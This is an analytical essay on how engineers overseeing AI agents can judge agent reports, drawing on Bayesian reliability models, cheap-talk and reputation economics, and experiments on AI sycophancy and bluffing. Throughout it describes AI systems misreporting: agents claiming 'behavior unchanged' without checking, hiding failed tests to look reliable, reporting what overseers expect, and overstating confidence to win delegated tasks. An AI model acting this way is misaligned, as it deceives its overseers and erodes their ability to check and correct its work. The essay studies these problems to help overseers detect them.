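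belief = h[r + (1 − r)a] / [rh + (1 − r)a]

Suppose the engineer starts with trust of 0.6 in the payment agent and assumes that an unreliable agent would write "behavior unchanged" half the time, so a is 0.5. The engineer also thinks competent rewrites usually preserve behavior, and so gives the claim a prior of 0.8. In 1,000 such cases, the agent would be reliable in 600 and truthfully report "unchanged" in 480 of those. It would be unreliable in the other 400, report "unchanged" in 200 of those, and be right by luck in 160. Of the 680 reports of "unchanged", 480 come from a reliable agent and 640 are true. The engineer's trust should rise from 0.6 to 0.71, and belief in the claim from 0.8 to 0.94.

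A colleague trusts the agent just as much but thinks that large rewrites nearly always change something, so gives the claim a prior of 0.05. In 1,000 such cases, the report "unchanged" would come from a reliable agent 30 times and from an unreliable one 200 times, and the unreliable one would be right in 10 of those. The colleague's belief in the claim rises from 0.05 to 0.17, but trust in the agent falls from 0.6 to 0.13. Both people reasoned correctly from the same report.

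Trust rises exactly when h is greater than a, because the new trust equals the old trust multiplied by h and divided by the total probability of hearing the claim, rh + (1 − r)a. That total is a weighted average of h and a, so h is greater than the total only if h is greater than a. Belief in the claim, however, always rises unless the overseer was already certain about the claim or certain that the source was unreliable. Henderson and Gebharter point out in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that one report can therefore move two people's trust in the source in opposite directions, but not their belief in the claim.

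A value of 0.5 for a is probably too low for "behavior unchanged," given how often agents bluffed in the experiments described earlier. The table shows the results if an unreliable agent would report "unchanged" 95% of the time, with initial trust at 0.6 throughout.

| Report | Prior (h) | Chance that an unreliable agent would say it (a) | Trust afterwards | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
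| "Unchanged," read by the engineer | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| "Unchanged," read by the colleague | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| "Unchanged," read by the engineer | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| "Something changed," read by the engineer | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

In the third row, the claim is plausible and probably true, but the engineer should trust the agent slightly less after hearing it. In the last row, the same agent reports a fault that the engineer thought unlikely, and trust in the agent rises to 0.86, because an agent that hadn't done the work would hardly ever report such a fault. An engineer who trusted the agent more for plausible claims and less for implausible ones would adjust trust in the wrong direction in both rows.

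Price's lottery also fits the model. With 1,000 tickets and an unreliable source that picks numbers at random, h and a are both 0.001. Trust stays at 0.6, and belief that the reported ticket won rises from 0.001 to just over 0.6. With a million tickets, belief would still rise to about 0.6, so Price was right that a claim about which ticket won a fair lottery is as credible as its source is reliable.

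### Sources that are worse than random

The worst source in Bovens and Hartmann's model is merely uninformative. A model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere also allows for sources that are usually wrong. It represents reliability as a scale from always wrong to always right, and the hearer spreads probability over the whole scale. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, call a source at the lower end "anti-reliable," and give the example of a used-car dealer whose praise for one car makes you prefer the other.

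In this model, an agent's assertion can make a plausible claim less likely. If the engineer expects the agent to be right only 30% of the time, a claim with a prior of 0.8 falls to 0.63 once the agent asserts it. The model also has no separate parameter a to estimate. The hearer's trust in the source rises if the claim's prior was above 0.5 and falls if it was below.

An agent that writes "unchanged" without looking is unreliable in Bovens and Hartmann's sense, because its report carries no information about refunds. It would be anti-reliable if it were more likely to write "unchanged" when it had broken something than when it hadn't, for example because it noticed the damage and hid it. That takes more knowledge of the program than bluffing does. The engineer should therefore have evidence of concealment before treating the report as a sign that the opposite is true, since a few implausible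 claims are at least as likely to come from carelessness.

### How people revise their trust

Collins and colleagues tested in five experiments whether people's reasoning matches these normative models. The first four used short scenarios in which a trustworthy or untrustworthy person made an expected or unexpected claim. In one scenario, Michael, who is either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, says that one of the best remedies for a severe cough is either lots to drink or valium. Each participant saw only one of the four combinations, on six topics in the first two experiments and five in the next two, and gave ratings from 0 to 10.

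| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 99, mostly from Lund University mailing lists | The claim, before and after learning who made it | Up 1.84 with a reliable source, down 0.72 with an unreliable one |
| 1b | 131, recruited the same way | The source, before and after hearing the claim | Up 0.45 after an expected claim, down 1.12 after an unexpected one |
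| 2a | 79 online workers | Same as 1a | Up 2.23 with a reliable source, down 1.73 with an unreliable one |
| 2b | 79 online workers | Same as 1b | Up 0.51 after an expected claim, down 0.20 after an unexpected one (inconclusive) |
| 3 | 416 online workers, in two samples | A second, neutral claim by the same source | 0.64 higher if the first claim was expected than if it was unexpected |

In Experiment 3, which never mentioned reliability, participants read that they had overheard Michael recommend, for example, valium for a cough, and that he later told them a new medicine called Fluentem could prevent heart attacks and strokes. They rated only the Fluentem claim, but their ratings depended on what Michael had said about coughs, so they seem to have judged him by the first claim without being asked to. Compared with a third group that read only the Fluentem claim, participants rated it 0.56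 lower after an unexpected first claim and 0.09 higher after an expected one, but neither difference was conclusive by the researchers' own standard.

These results are good evidence that people judge a source by what it says, and then use that judgment on its next claim. The result in Experiment 2b may be weak because the "unexpected" claims were not unexpected enough. Participants in 1a initially rated them 2.96 out of 10 on average, but the online workers in 2a rated them 4.31. Under either model, claims that close to the midpoint should hardly affect trust if an unreliable source makes them about half the time.

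The evidence that people treat some sources as anti-reliable is less convincing. Untrustworthy speakers lowered ratings in 1a and 2a, as Olsson and Angere's model allows and Bovens and Hartmann's does not. But participants rated how convincing the claim was, and they could find a claim less convincing when it comes from a drug addict without thinking it more likely to be false. An addict who recommends valium also has an obvious interest in doing so, like Laplace's witness with the side bet.

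The experiments also didn't vary a, the chance that a bad source would make the same claim anyway, so they can't show whether people would notice that a bluffing agent would also say "behavior unchanged".

### Trust that confirms itself

Within the model, it isn't circular to trust an agent more because you agree with it, and then believe the claim more because you trust the agent. Both new numbers come from a single calculation that uses the report once. The reasoning becomes circular if the engineer uses the report again. If the engineer rereads it with trust at 0.71 and belief at 0.94, and updates as if it were new, trust rises to 0.82 and belief to 0.99, although the engineer has learned nothing. People are unlikely to make this mistake in an explicit calculation, but it is easy to make informally, by thinking that the report sounds right, so the agent must be good, so the report can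 be relied on.

The same thing can happen across several claims, where it is harder to notice. Suppose the agent reports separately on five modules of the payment program and says each time that nothing has changed. The engineer gives each claim a prior of 0.8, treats the claims as independent, and assumes as before that an unreliable agent would say this half the time. Each report multiplies the odds that the agent is reliable by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. After five reports, the engineer's trust in the agent has risen from 0.6 to 0.94 without anyone checking a single claim.

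The agent's sixth claim is that the company can safely delete the old transaction records, which the engineer would have given a 5% chance of being true. At the original level of trust, the report would have raised this to 17%, but at the new level it raises it to 63%. If an unreliable agent would write "unchanged" every time, though, each of the five earlier reports should have lowered trust slightly, leaving it at 0.33. The engineer's trust comes almost entirely from the engineer's own opinions about the five modules and a wrong guess about the value of a, and the engineer is now using it to judge a claim about something else.

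Differences in trust can also drive people's beliefs further apart. Henderson and Gebharter imagine two jurors who hear one report that points to guilt and another that points to innocence. Alice starts out 75% sure of guilt and Bob 25%. Alice gives the first source a 0.6 chance of being reliable and the second 0.4, and Bob does the opposite. If an unreliable source would point to guilt 40% of the time, Alice ends up 87% sure of guilt and Bob 20%, even though both updated correctly. In this model, people who disagree about guilt move further apart only if they also trust the sources differently, which happens when they have been judging the same sources by how plausible their claims sound.

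Alice and Bob start far apart, but large disagreements can also grow from small biases. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2023) models a person who follows a long series of political questions and never learns the answers. The person forms a rough opinion on each question, compares it with various news sources' reports, and learns to trust the sources that tend to match. The person assumes that their own reasoning is unbiased, but it leans slightly to one side.

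Without such a lean, a person who knew how accurate their own reasoning was would eventually trust each source in line with its true accuracy. With a small lean, they may come to trust biased sources on their own side more than accurate neutral ones, and to regard the other side's sources as worse than random. They may also become overconfident in their own judgment. Hearing from both sides can reduce these problems, leave them unchanged, or make them worse.

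A small bias has such a large effect because the person judges sources by how well they agree with the person's own opinions, which are only weakly correlated with the truth. Suppose those opinions have a correlation of 0.1 with the truth and 0.1 with the position of the person's party, and the party's position is uncorrelated with the truth. Then a perfectly accurate source and a source that only repeats the party line will both have a correlation of 0.1 with the person's opinions, so the person can't tell them apart. If the person's opinions had a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, the same bias would hardly matter.

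Gentzkow and colleagues derived this result in a theoretical model of news and did not study people who oversee AI. But an engineer who skims a million lines of code also gets only weak evidence of whether it is correct, and the bias needn't be political. The engineer may be slightly too willing to approve code that reads the same in the old language and the new one. An agent that translates line by line will produce a lot of such code, and will seem more reliable to this engineer than it is. Later feedback on whether claims were true would correct the error, but the person in the model never gets any.

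Grading sources by the plausibility of their claims might still be worthwhile if it made people's beliefs more accurate on average. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) tested this by simulating groups of 30, 60 or 90 members trying to work out whether a single claim was true. Members received evidence that was right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time, and could tell their neighbors what they had concluded. In some groups, members adjusted their trust in each source according to how expected its statements were. In others, they always assumed that every source was right 66% of the time.

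The two methods were surprisingly similar in accuracy. But groups that graded their sources polarized more often, meaning that at least one member became more than 99.9% sure the claim was true while another became just as sure it was false. Groups whose members never communicated polarized only if they graded sources. Communication made polarization more common with either method, and combining communication with grading was especially bad in larger groups.

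Part of the effect of group size may come from how polarization is defined, since a larger group is more likely to contain at least one extremist on each side. The researchers reply that isolated members with fixed trust didn't polarize at any group size. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because if those members never become extremists, a larger group of them won't contain any either. Comparing the two methods at the same group size avoids this problem.

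The result on accuracy matters more to an overseer. In these simulations, people who ignored plausibility when judging their sources did about as well as people who used it, and fewer of their groups contained somebody who was almost certain of something false. However, a fixed, moderate level of trust was safe there because the evidence was always right more often than not, and it would be much less safe with an agent that might be bluffing.

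### When the inference is sound

An overseer can learn about a source from the plausibility of its claims, but only if the overseer's priors are good. If an engineer gives a certain kind of claim a prior of 0.8, about 80% of such claims should turn out to be true. The right prior depends heavily on how the engineer reads the claim. Given the regressions in Bun's port, the literal claim that a rewrite of that size changes nothing deserves a prior close to zero, but the claim that nearly all payments come out the same might well deserve 0.8. An engineer who gives the literal claim a prior of 0.8 will give the agent credit for saying something false.

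The source's errors also have to be independent of those priors. In the model, an unreliable source is as likely to make the claim when it is false as when it is true, and a doesn't depend on what the hearer finds plausible. This assumption is reasonable for a faulty thermometer, but less so for an agent that learned to program from the same kinds of code as the engineer and may have picked up the same misconceptions. An agent that overlooked something like the function call missing from Bun's port would report that nothing had changed, and an engineer who overlooked it for the same reason would find the report plausible. For mistakes that the two share, h and a are both high, so agreement between the engineer and the agent is weak evidence that the agent is reliable.

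Finally, the speaker must not choose its claims to fit what the hearer already thinks. Price excluded this case by assuming that the witness had no motive to deceive, and Laplace's example of a witness with a bet on number 79 shows why that assumption matters. An unreliable agent that knows what the engineer expects can say exactly that, which pushes a toward 1 for the claims with the highest priors. Trust rises only if h is greater than a, and h can't be greater than 1, so even the most plausible claim can't raise trust in such an agent.

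## Why would a speaker that wants to be believed say what the overseer already thinks?

If the engineer knew that an unreliable agent always wrote "behavior unchanged," each report would slightly lower the engineer's trust in it, so a shrewder agent would occasionally report a fault. Suppose the engineer gives "unchanged" a prior of 0.8, and an unreliable agent writes "unchanged" in 80% of its reports and "something changed" in the rest, without checking anything. Then, for both claims, the probability a that an unreliable source makes the claim equals the claim's prior h.

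With a = h, the formulas for trust and belief become much simpler:

trust = rh / [rh + (1 − r)h] = r

belief = h[r + (1 − r)h] / h = r + (1 − r)h

Trust stays at r whatever the agent says, so the engineer learns nothing about the agent from how plausible its claims are. The engineer's belief in what the agent reports still rises. If r is 0.6, belief in "unchanged" rises from 0.8 to 0.92 when the agent reports it, and belief in "something changed" would rise from 0.2 to 0.68 if the agent reported that instead. Price's lottery was a harmless example of this case, since a and h were also equal there.

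This is dangerous if the engineer doesn't know the agent is doing it. An engineer who still sets a at 0.5 will trust the agent more after each report of "unchanged," when trust should have stayed at 0.6. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar mistake. If a chatbot picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis and the user assumes it picked them fairly, the user becomes overconfident, even if they update perfectly rationally and don't want to be agreed with.

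### A source that wants to look accurate

A speaker can have a good reason to match the hearer's prior exactly. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, set out to explain why news outlets slant their reports toward what their audiences already believe. They assumed that the audience wants the truth and the outlet wants a reputation for accuracy. Applied to the payment program, their model works like this:

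- Refunds in the new program either work or fail. The engineer's prior that they work, θ, is 0.7.
- A high-quality agent knows which is true and says so.
- An ordinary agent runs a test that gives the right answer with probability π, here 0.8, and then decides what to report.
- The engineer reads the report without knowing which kind of agent wrote it, and revises trust in the agent. An ordinary agent wants that trust to be as high as possible.

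If refunds work in 700 of 1,000 such programs, high-quality agents would report 700 successes and 300 failures. Honest ordinary agents would report 620 successes and 380 failures, because their tests would miss 60 of the real failures and raise 140 false alarms. Since ordinary agents would report failure more often, each such report would lower the engineer's trust in the agent that made it. An ordinary agent could look better by hiding some of its failed tests.

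It can't hide all of them, because then only high-quality agents would ever report a failure, and reporting one would be the best possible way to look good. The pressure disappears only when both reports leave trust where it was, which means that the ordinary agent has to report working refunds 700 times, as often as the prior says. To get there from 620, it suppresses 80 of its 380 failed tests, or 21%. In general, the share of contrary evidence it suppresses is

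(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π]

and with these numbers, that is 0.08/0.38, or 0.21.

The ordinary agent is right 78% of the time instead of 80%, because about 51 of the 80 suppressed results were correct and 29 were false alarms. But the engineer mostly needs the agent to report broken refunds, and the share of broken programs that it reports falls from 80% to 63%.

The stronger the engineer's prior, the more evidence the agent hides. A more accurate test reduces this, so at 90% accuracy the agent would hide only 12% of its failed tests. The engineer's initial trust doesn't appear in the formula, so even a small chance that an agent is high-quality gives ordinary agents a reason to imitate one. Worse outcomes are also possible in the model when nobody ever learns the truth. An ordinary agent could ignore its test and randomly report working refunds 70% of the time, like the agent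 that had checked nothing.

Both sides can lose from this. The engineer gets a less useful report, and the agent gains almost nothing from the distortion, since neither report raises trust. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that if high-quality sources are rare, ordinary ones would do better if forced to tell the truth, because customers would pay more for honest reports and reputations would hardly change. But an ordinary source can't just promise to be honest. If the engineer believed the agent's promise, each failed test it reported would again lower trust, so the agent would again benefit from hiding a few.

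Feedback, meaning later information that shows whether a claim was true, reduces the distortion. High-quality sources in this model are never wrong, so a source caught in one error must be ordinary. After a failed test, there is a 63% chance that refunds really are broken. If the truth always comes out, an agent that reports "refunds work" will be caught in an error 63% of the time, compared with 37% for one that reports the failure, so the agent does better to report the failure.

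Feedback can have this effect even when it isn't certain. As feedback becomes more frequent, the ordinary source distorts less, and above some threshold it reports every test honestly. In the model, that threshold is about 38% of cases if the agent's reward is proportional to the engineer's trust and that trust starts at 0.5. This fits some of what Gentzkow and Shapiro report about the news. Local sports columnists, whose forecasts can be checked against the result within days, do not excessively favor the home team.

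An engineer's feedback is usually more one-sided than this. If refunds fail after a rollout, customers will complain, but if the engineer holds the program back because of a reported failure, nobody may ever find out whether the report was right. An ordinary agent that knew this would see reporting faults as safer than the model implies. Audits, which check a sample of claims against the truth, could supply feedback in both cases.

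### When surprising answers get more scrutiny

A speaker's incentive to lean toward what the hearer already believes depends partly on the question having only two answers. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) studies questions that call for an estimate, where this incentive can reverse.

Suppose the engineer expects a payment to take 100 milliseconds in the new program, and the agent's measurements point to 200. A sensible estimate lies in between, and the better the measurements, the closer it is to 200. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples, a model as good as its maker advertises would move 97% of the way and answer 197, while a model with weaker evidence would move 30% of the way and answer 130. An answer far from the engineer's expectation is therefore a sign of reliability. To look strong, a weak model should exaggerate, and if nobody ever checks,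 its best policy is to make every departure from the engineer's expectation 1.8 times as large, which here means answering 154.

Checking answers at random reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. The factor is 1.19 if the engineer checks a quarter of all answers, and still about 1.06 if the engineer checks every one.

The result changes if the engineer mostly checks answers that seem odd. A check hurts the weaker model even when it has been honest, because its estimates tend to be further from the truth. It therefore gains from giving answers that attract fewer checks. In the same example, if the chance of a check rises from zero for expected answers to a quarter for very surprising ones, the model's best policy is to shade its estimate toward the engineer's expectation about 85% of the time, even though nobody has rewarded it for agreeing.

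This adds to the case against using plausibility to decide what to check, because doing so may lead a strategic speaker to produce more plausible errors. Checking claims regardless of how surprising they are would remove that incentive, but Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes complete honesty the best policy in their model. They assume that the user knows the company's reporting policy and that the company cares only about looking reliable, so the result describes an incentive and doesn't measure what chatbots do.

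"Behavior unchanged" is a yes-or-no claim, so an agent that wants to be believed will probably lean toward the engineer's prior when reporting it. The agent's estimates of speed or error rates could be distorted in either direction, depending on how the engineer checks them.

### Yes-men and advisers with their own goals

An overseer can also reward agreement directly, without meaning to. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective evaluation.

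*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a boss who has a rough estimate of some number and an employee who can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. This works as long as the employee doesn't know that estimate, because working on the problem is then the best way to get close to it. But an employee who can find out what the boss thinks will put the effort into finding that out instead. Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to drop such incentives so that their workers stay honest.

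Overcoming Bias points out that a boss in this position should hide their opinion for as long as possible. Real bosses often reveal it early, perhaps because their own bosses judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. An engineer following this advice would ask "what happens to refunds?" instead of "refunds still work, right?" This takes little effort and is probably worth doing, though an AI trained on the work of many engineers may be able to guess what this one expects.

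In these models, the speaker wants the hearer to think well of it. A speaker may instead want the hearer to do something. Crawford and Sobel analyzed this case in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Economists call it cheap talk because the choice of message affects the speaker only through how the hearer responds.

Suppose the new program can safely take over some share of the company's payments, from 0 to 100%, and only the agent knows that share. The engineer wants to move that share, and the agent wants to move 12 percentage points more. If the engineer believed any number the agent gave, the agent would overstate the share by 12 points. An engineer who expected this would subtract 12, the agent would then want to add 24, and so on, so no exact number can be credible.

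A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the agent says only whether the safe share is below or above 26%. If all shares are equally likely, the engineer's best response is to move 13% after "below" and 63% after "above." An agent that knows the share is exactly 26% would like the engineer to move 38%, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no reason to prefer one message. It prefers "below" if the true share is lower and "above" if it is higher, so it tells the truth in both cases. With a conflict of only 4 points, the agent can truthfully distinguish up to four ranges. With a conflict of 25 points or more, nothing it says is informative.

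An agent with this motive has no reason to copy the engineer's prior, and it can be honest while saying little. The engineer might hear "most payments are safe to move" and correctly find it plausible. But to interpret the message, the engineer needs to know how far the agent's goal differs from their own, and they can't learn that from the message's plausibility.

### How training can do this without a motive

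In the economic models, speakers choose their words for a purpose, but training can produce the same answers in a system with no such purpose. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known argument for this.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. The AI contains a model that predicts what the security camera will show. Some plans would keep the diamond safe, while others would replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video looked the same. The model has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, so in some sense it represents the tampering internally. The owners want to train a "reporter," an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but they can train it only on cases where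 people can give an answer.

Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The "direct translator" finds the answer in the model's own understanding of what happened. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and says that. When people judge correctly, both reporters give the same answer and earn the same reward. When a person makes a mistake, the simulator repeats it and the translator loses points for answering correctly. If people gave wrong answers to 20 of 1,000 training questions, the simulator would score 1,000 and the translator 980.

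In the payment example, a simulator would report that refunds work whenever an engineer reading the code would think they do. Its claims would be as plausible as possible to the engineer, but they would be false whenever the engineer was mistaken, which is when the engineer needed help.

A simulator that always gave the most likely answer would push a toward 1 for the claims the engineer finds most plausible, but a simulator can also produce a = h. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict. It objects that a reporter could use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to sample from the answers a person would consider, with the probabilities that person would give them. Its answers would then vary a lot but still depend only on what the person believes.

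The argument shows that the reward can't distinguish the translator from the simulator, and that graders' mistakes favor the simulator. It doesn't show that training produces simulators. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would find, and they deliberately look for the worst case. The translator has an advantage because the model has already worked out what is happening, but the simulator has one when people's reasoning is simpler to copy than the model's own understanding is to translate. Experiments on training for human approval, discussed later, are better evidence of how often training produces simulators.

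Much of this training asks people to choose between two answers. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models that choice as a contest for a judge's approval between an expert, who knows the truth, and a "quack," who knows nothing. The judge knows only enough to rule some answers out. If the judge can't rule out either answer and tosses a coin, the quack should give a moderate answer, because moderate answers are the hardest to rule out. But if the judge instead leans toward the less expected answer by the right amount, moderate answers lose their advantage. The expert then tells the truth, and the quack does best by giving each answer as often as it is true, so a = h again.

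Leaning this way doesn't make the judge less accurate, because in a tie both speakers are equally likely to be the expert. If the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1 and the judge's own information is accurate to within 0.5, the judge picks the expert 79% of the time, and no other way of questioning the two speakers would do better. This would be easy to try in training, but raters would have to lean by the right amount, and only when they really can't tell which answer is more likely to be right. The quack also goes back to safer answers if correct answers rarely lie at the extremes, or if it starts with the better reputation. If the model is right about reputation, a well-regarded chatbot's fabrications will be more conventional, and so harder to notice, than those of a chatbot nobody trusts.

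### Models and tests of AI advisers

An adviser that wants to do harm is the hardest case for a plausibility check. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a designer who knows that a risky treatment helps 40% of patients, but not which ones. The designer asks an AI how a trait that 40% of patients have relates to who benefits. In the worst case, the treatment helps everyone with the trait and nobody without it. A hostile AI can report that the treatment helps nobody with the trait and two-thirds of those without it. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with everything the designer knows, and the designer treats everyone without the trait, none of whom benefit.

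No check against prior knowledge would catch this report. Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit how many cases the AI can affect. If the designer knows that a quarter of patients need treatment and gives the AI only a trait that picks out 1% of patients, a lie can cause at most 1% of patients to get the wrong treatment. Similarly, an engineer could let the agent's report decide what happens to 1% of payments and keep the rest on the old program. This limit would also make an honest agent's advice less useful.

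*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight language models behave when honesty conflicts with their stated interests. The models played the cheap talk game, sending nearly 40,000 messages in total. A model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver who wanted to match that number, but the model's payoff was highest when the receiver's answer exceeded the number by a fixed amount.

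The models mostly reported the true number plus the amount by which they wanted the receiver to overshoot, whereas the theory predicts vague messages. When that amount was 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of the true number plus 0.01. When it was 0.12, the messages carried 82% of the available information (leaving out one model that often ignored the required format), compared with 18% in the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximize their payoff instead of being honest made hardly any difference.

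These reports were truthful only in a loose sense, because a receiver who took them at face value would be wrong by the full amount of the exaggeration every time. But the exaggeration was so regular that the statistical receiver in the experiment could subtract it, so the models gained nothing from it. Vagueness wouldn't have helped them either. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models often stated a correct range, but following the hint nearly always left the models worse off. The experiment therefore shows that several models can produce the strategic answer, but it can't show whether they would use it where it would benefit them.

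In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) studied a situation where deception does benefit the speaker. An agent reports high or low confidence that it can do a task, and the user decides whether to hand the task over. The agent earns a fee for each task it gets, whether or not it succeeds, and its reputation affects whether it gets the next one. In a two-round version of this game, complete honesty is never an equilibrium. If users believed that every agent was honest, they would blame failures on bad luck, and an agent could overstate its confidence without losing trust.

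The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of succeeding at each task. It claimed high confidence in 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. They calculated that these reports would eliminate 68% of what a user could gain from delegating to an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how the agent bluffed would still suffer 71% of that loss, because a claim of high confidence no longer separates the easy tasks from the hard ones.

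The same thing happened with real math questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right. When asked directly, it gave an average confidence of 82% and was right 73% of the time. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

The two experiments don't really conflict. In the cheap talk game, a constant exaggeration did no lasting damage because the receiver could correct for it. In the confidence game, the model could send only two messages and needed a favorable yes-or-no decision, so bluffing could win it a fee. A report that a rewrite is finished is more like the confidence game, because the engineer will either accept or reject the work.

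### Does an AI act as if it wanted a reputation?

Much of this reasoning assumes that the speaker cares what the hearer will think of it later. The payment agent may never deal with this engineer again, so it probably has little use for a good reputation. Its developer has a clearer interest in one. Cheng and Reshidi therefore treat the company as the strategic speaker. It can't weigh up every answer, but it can decide in training how the model's answers depend on its information.

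It isn't clear that conformity benefits the company, though. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions on 30 kinds of problems, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the way a person was already leaning than against it. Among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite.

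Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect some flattery and allow for it, much as the hearers in the economic models do. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. A comparison with 102 other models found no trend toward more sycophancy over time. These results are good evidence against the simple view that the market rewards ever more agreement. They are weaker evidence about overseers, who have to judge work they can't see and whose approval may depend more on whether a report matches what they expected.

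Arghal and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether a model manages its reputation, using a two-round game with fees. Their model usually chose the report it expected to pay more over both rounds, and it bluffed more when the immediate fee mattered more, as theory predicts for an agent whose reputation is at risk. But it behaved the same way when its reputation was secure enough to survive a failure. It estimated a 68% chance that the user would accept a confident report when acceptance was in fact certain, and it bluffed 72% of the time where theory predicted it always would. It therefore acted roughly like an agent that wants a reputation but underestimates how secure that reputation is. Because the researchers supplied the fees and the future round, the experiment doesn't show that a coding agent would bring such a goal to an ordinary task.

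A human simulator can say what the overseer already thinks without wanting to be believed, because training rewarded it for saying what people would believe. An overseer reading one report couldn't tell it from a strategic speaker, but the difference matters when the overseer tries to use feedback. A speaker that cares about its reputation should become more honest if it learns that somebody will later check its claims. A human simulator may not, and the engineer's discovery that refunds were broken will change its later reports only if the correction is used in its training.

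## How well do people tell true AI claims from false ones?

If an AI reports whatever its overseer would believe, it will sound right even when it is wrong. Feedback would expose this, but often comes late or never. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how much late or missing feedback matters.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. For example, they had to say which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. They got about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor." In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, told to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, true or false.

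The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many participants it persuaded. Participants saw the correct answer after every conversation in Experiment 1 and never saw it in Experiment 2. In Experiment 3, the researchers randomly assigned participants to receive this feedback or not.

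| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Won over by an adviser that had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Persuasion rates are lower in Experiment 3 because its last conversation was about the question the participant was most confidently right about, so agreeing with the adviser was always a mistake. Experiments 1 and 2 used the question the participant was least sure of. The researchers estimate that about 40% of people would have switched answers on such a question by chance, and the adviser was right for roughly half of them. Still, the conversations did not help these participants. In Experiment 1, their average confidence on the last question rose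 from 21% to 76%, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

With feedback, people learned to rely less on a bad adviser, though 61% still followed one that they had just seen fail four times in a row. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. (The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.)

This result doesn't show that the participants were gullible, because they had very little information for judging the advisers. For the first four conversations, the researchers chose two questions that the participant had confidently got right and two that they had confidently got wrong. An adviser that was always right endorsed the two correct answers and disputed the two wrong ones, and an adviser that was always wrong did the reverse. So either adviser agreed with two answers the participant felt sure of and disputed two others. Someone who judged advisers by the plausibility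 of their answers, as Bovens and Hartmann's model recommends, would have trusted both equally.

So the experiment mostly shows how much plausibility helps people judge claims when their confident opinions are right half the time. That was nearly true of these participants on the other questions too, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. An engineer who knows the old payment program well has better priors, at least about that program.

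### Noticing an error without distrusting its source

The adviser's arguments still gave participants some indication of when it was wrong. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, among participants who got no feedback and disagreed with the adviser, it persuaded 81% when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. Yet participants who had heard it argue only for false answers were no harder to persuade in the last conversation. They had noticed particular errors without concluding that the adviser was unreliable.

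This differs from what Collins and colleagues found with written scenarios, where an odd claim about coughs affected how people rated the same speaker's next claim. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to blame the adviser for disagreeing.

How well people resisted false arguments also depended on how confident they already were. Across all four experiments, the researchers estimate that a true answer was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than a false one when the participant was 90% confident beforehand, but only about one point more persuasive at 50% confidence. People could tell good arguments from bad ones mainly on questions where they already had a firm opinion, and they don't usually ask an AI about those.

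The AI adviser had trouble defending some falsehoods. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The answer is day nine. When told to argue for day five, the adviser abandoned that position in 54% of conversations. Anyone can check the day-five answer in one step, unlike a claim such as "behavior unchanged."

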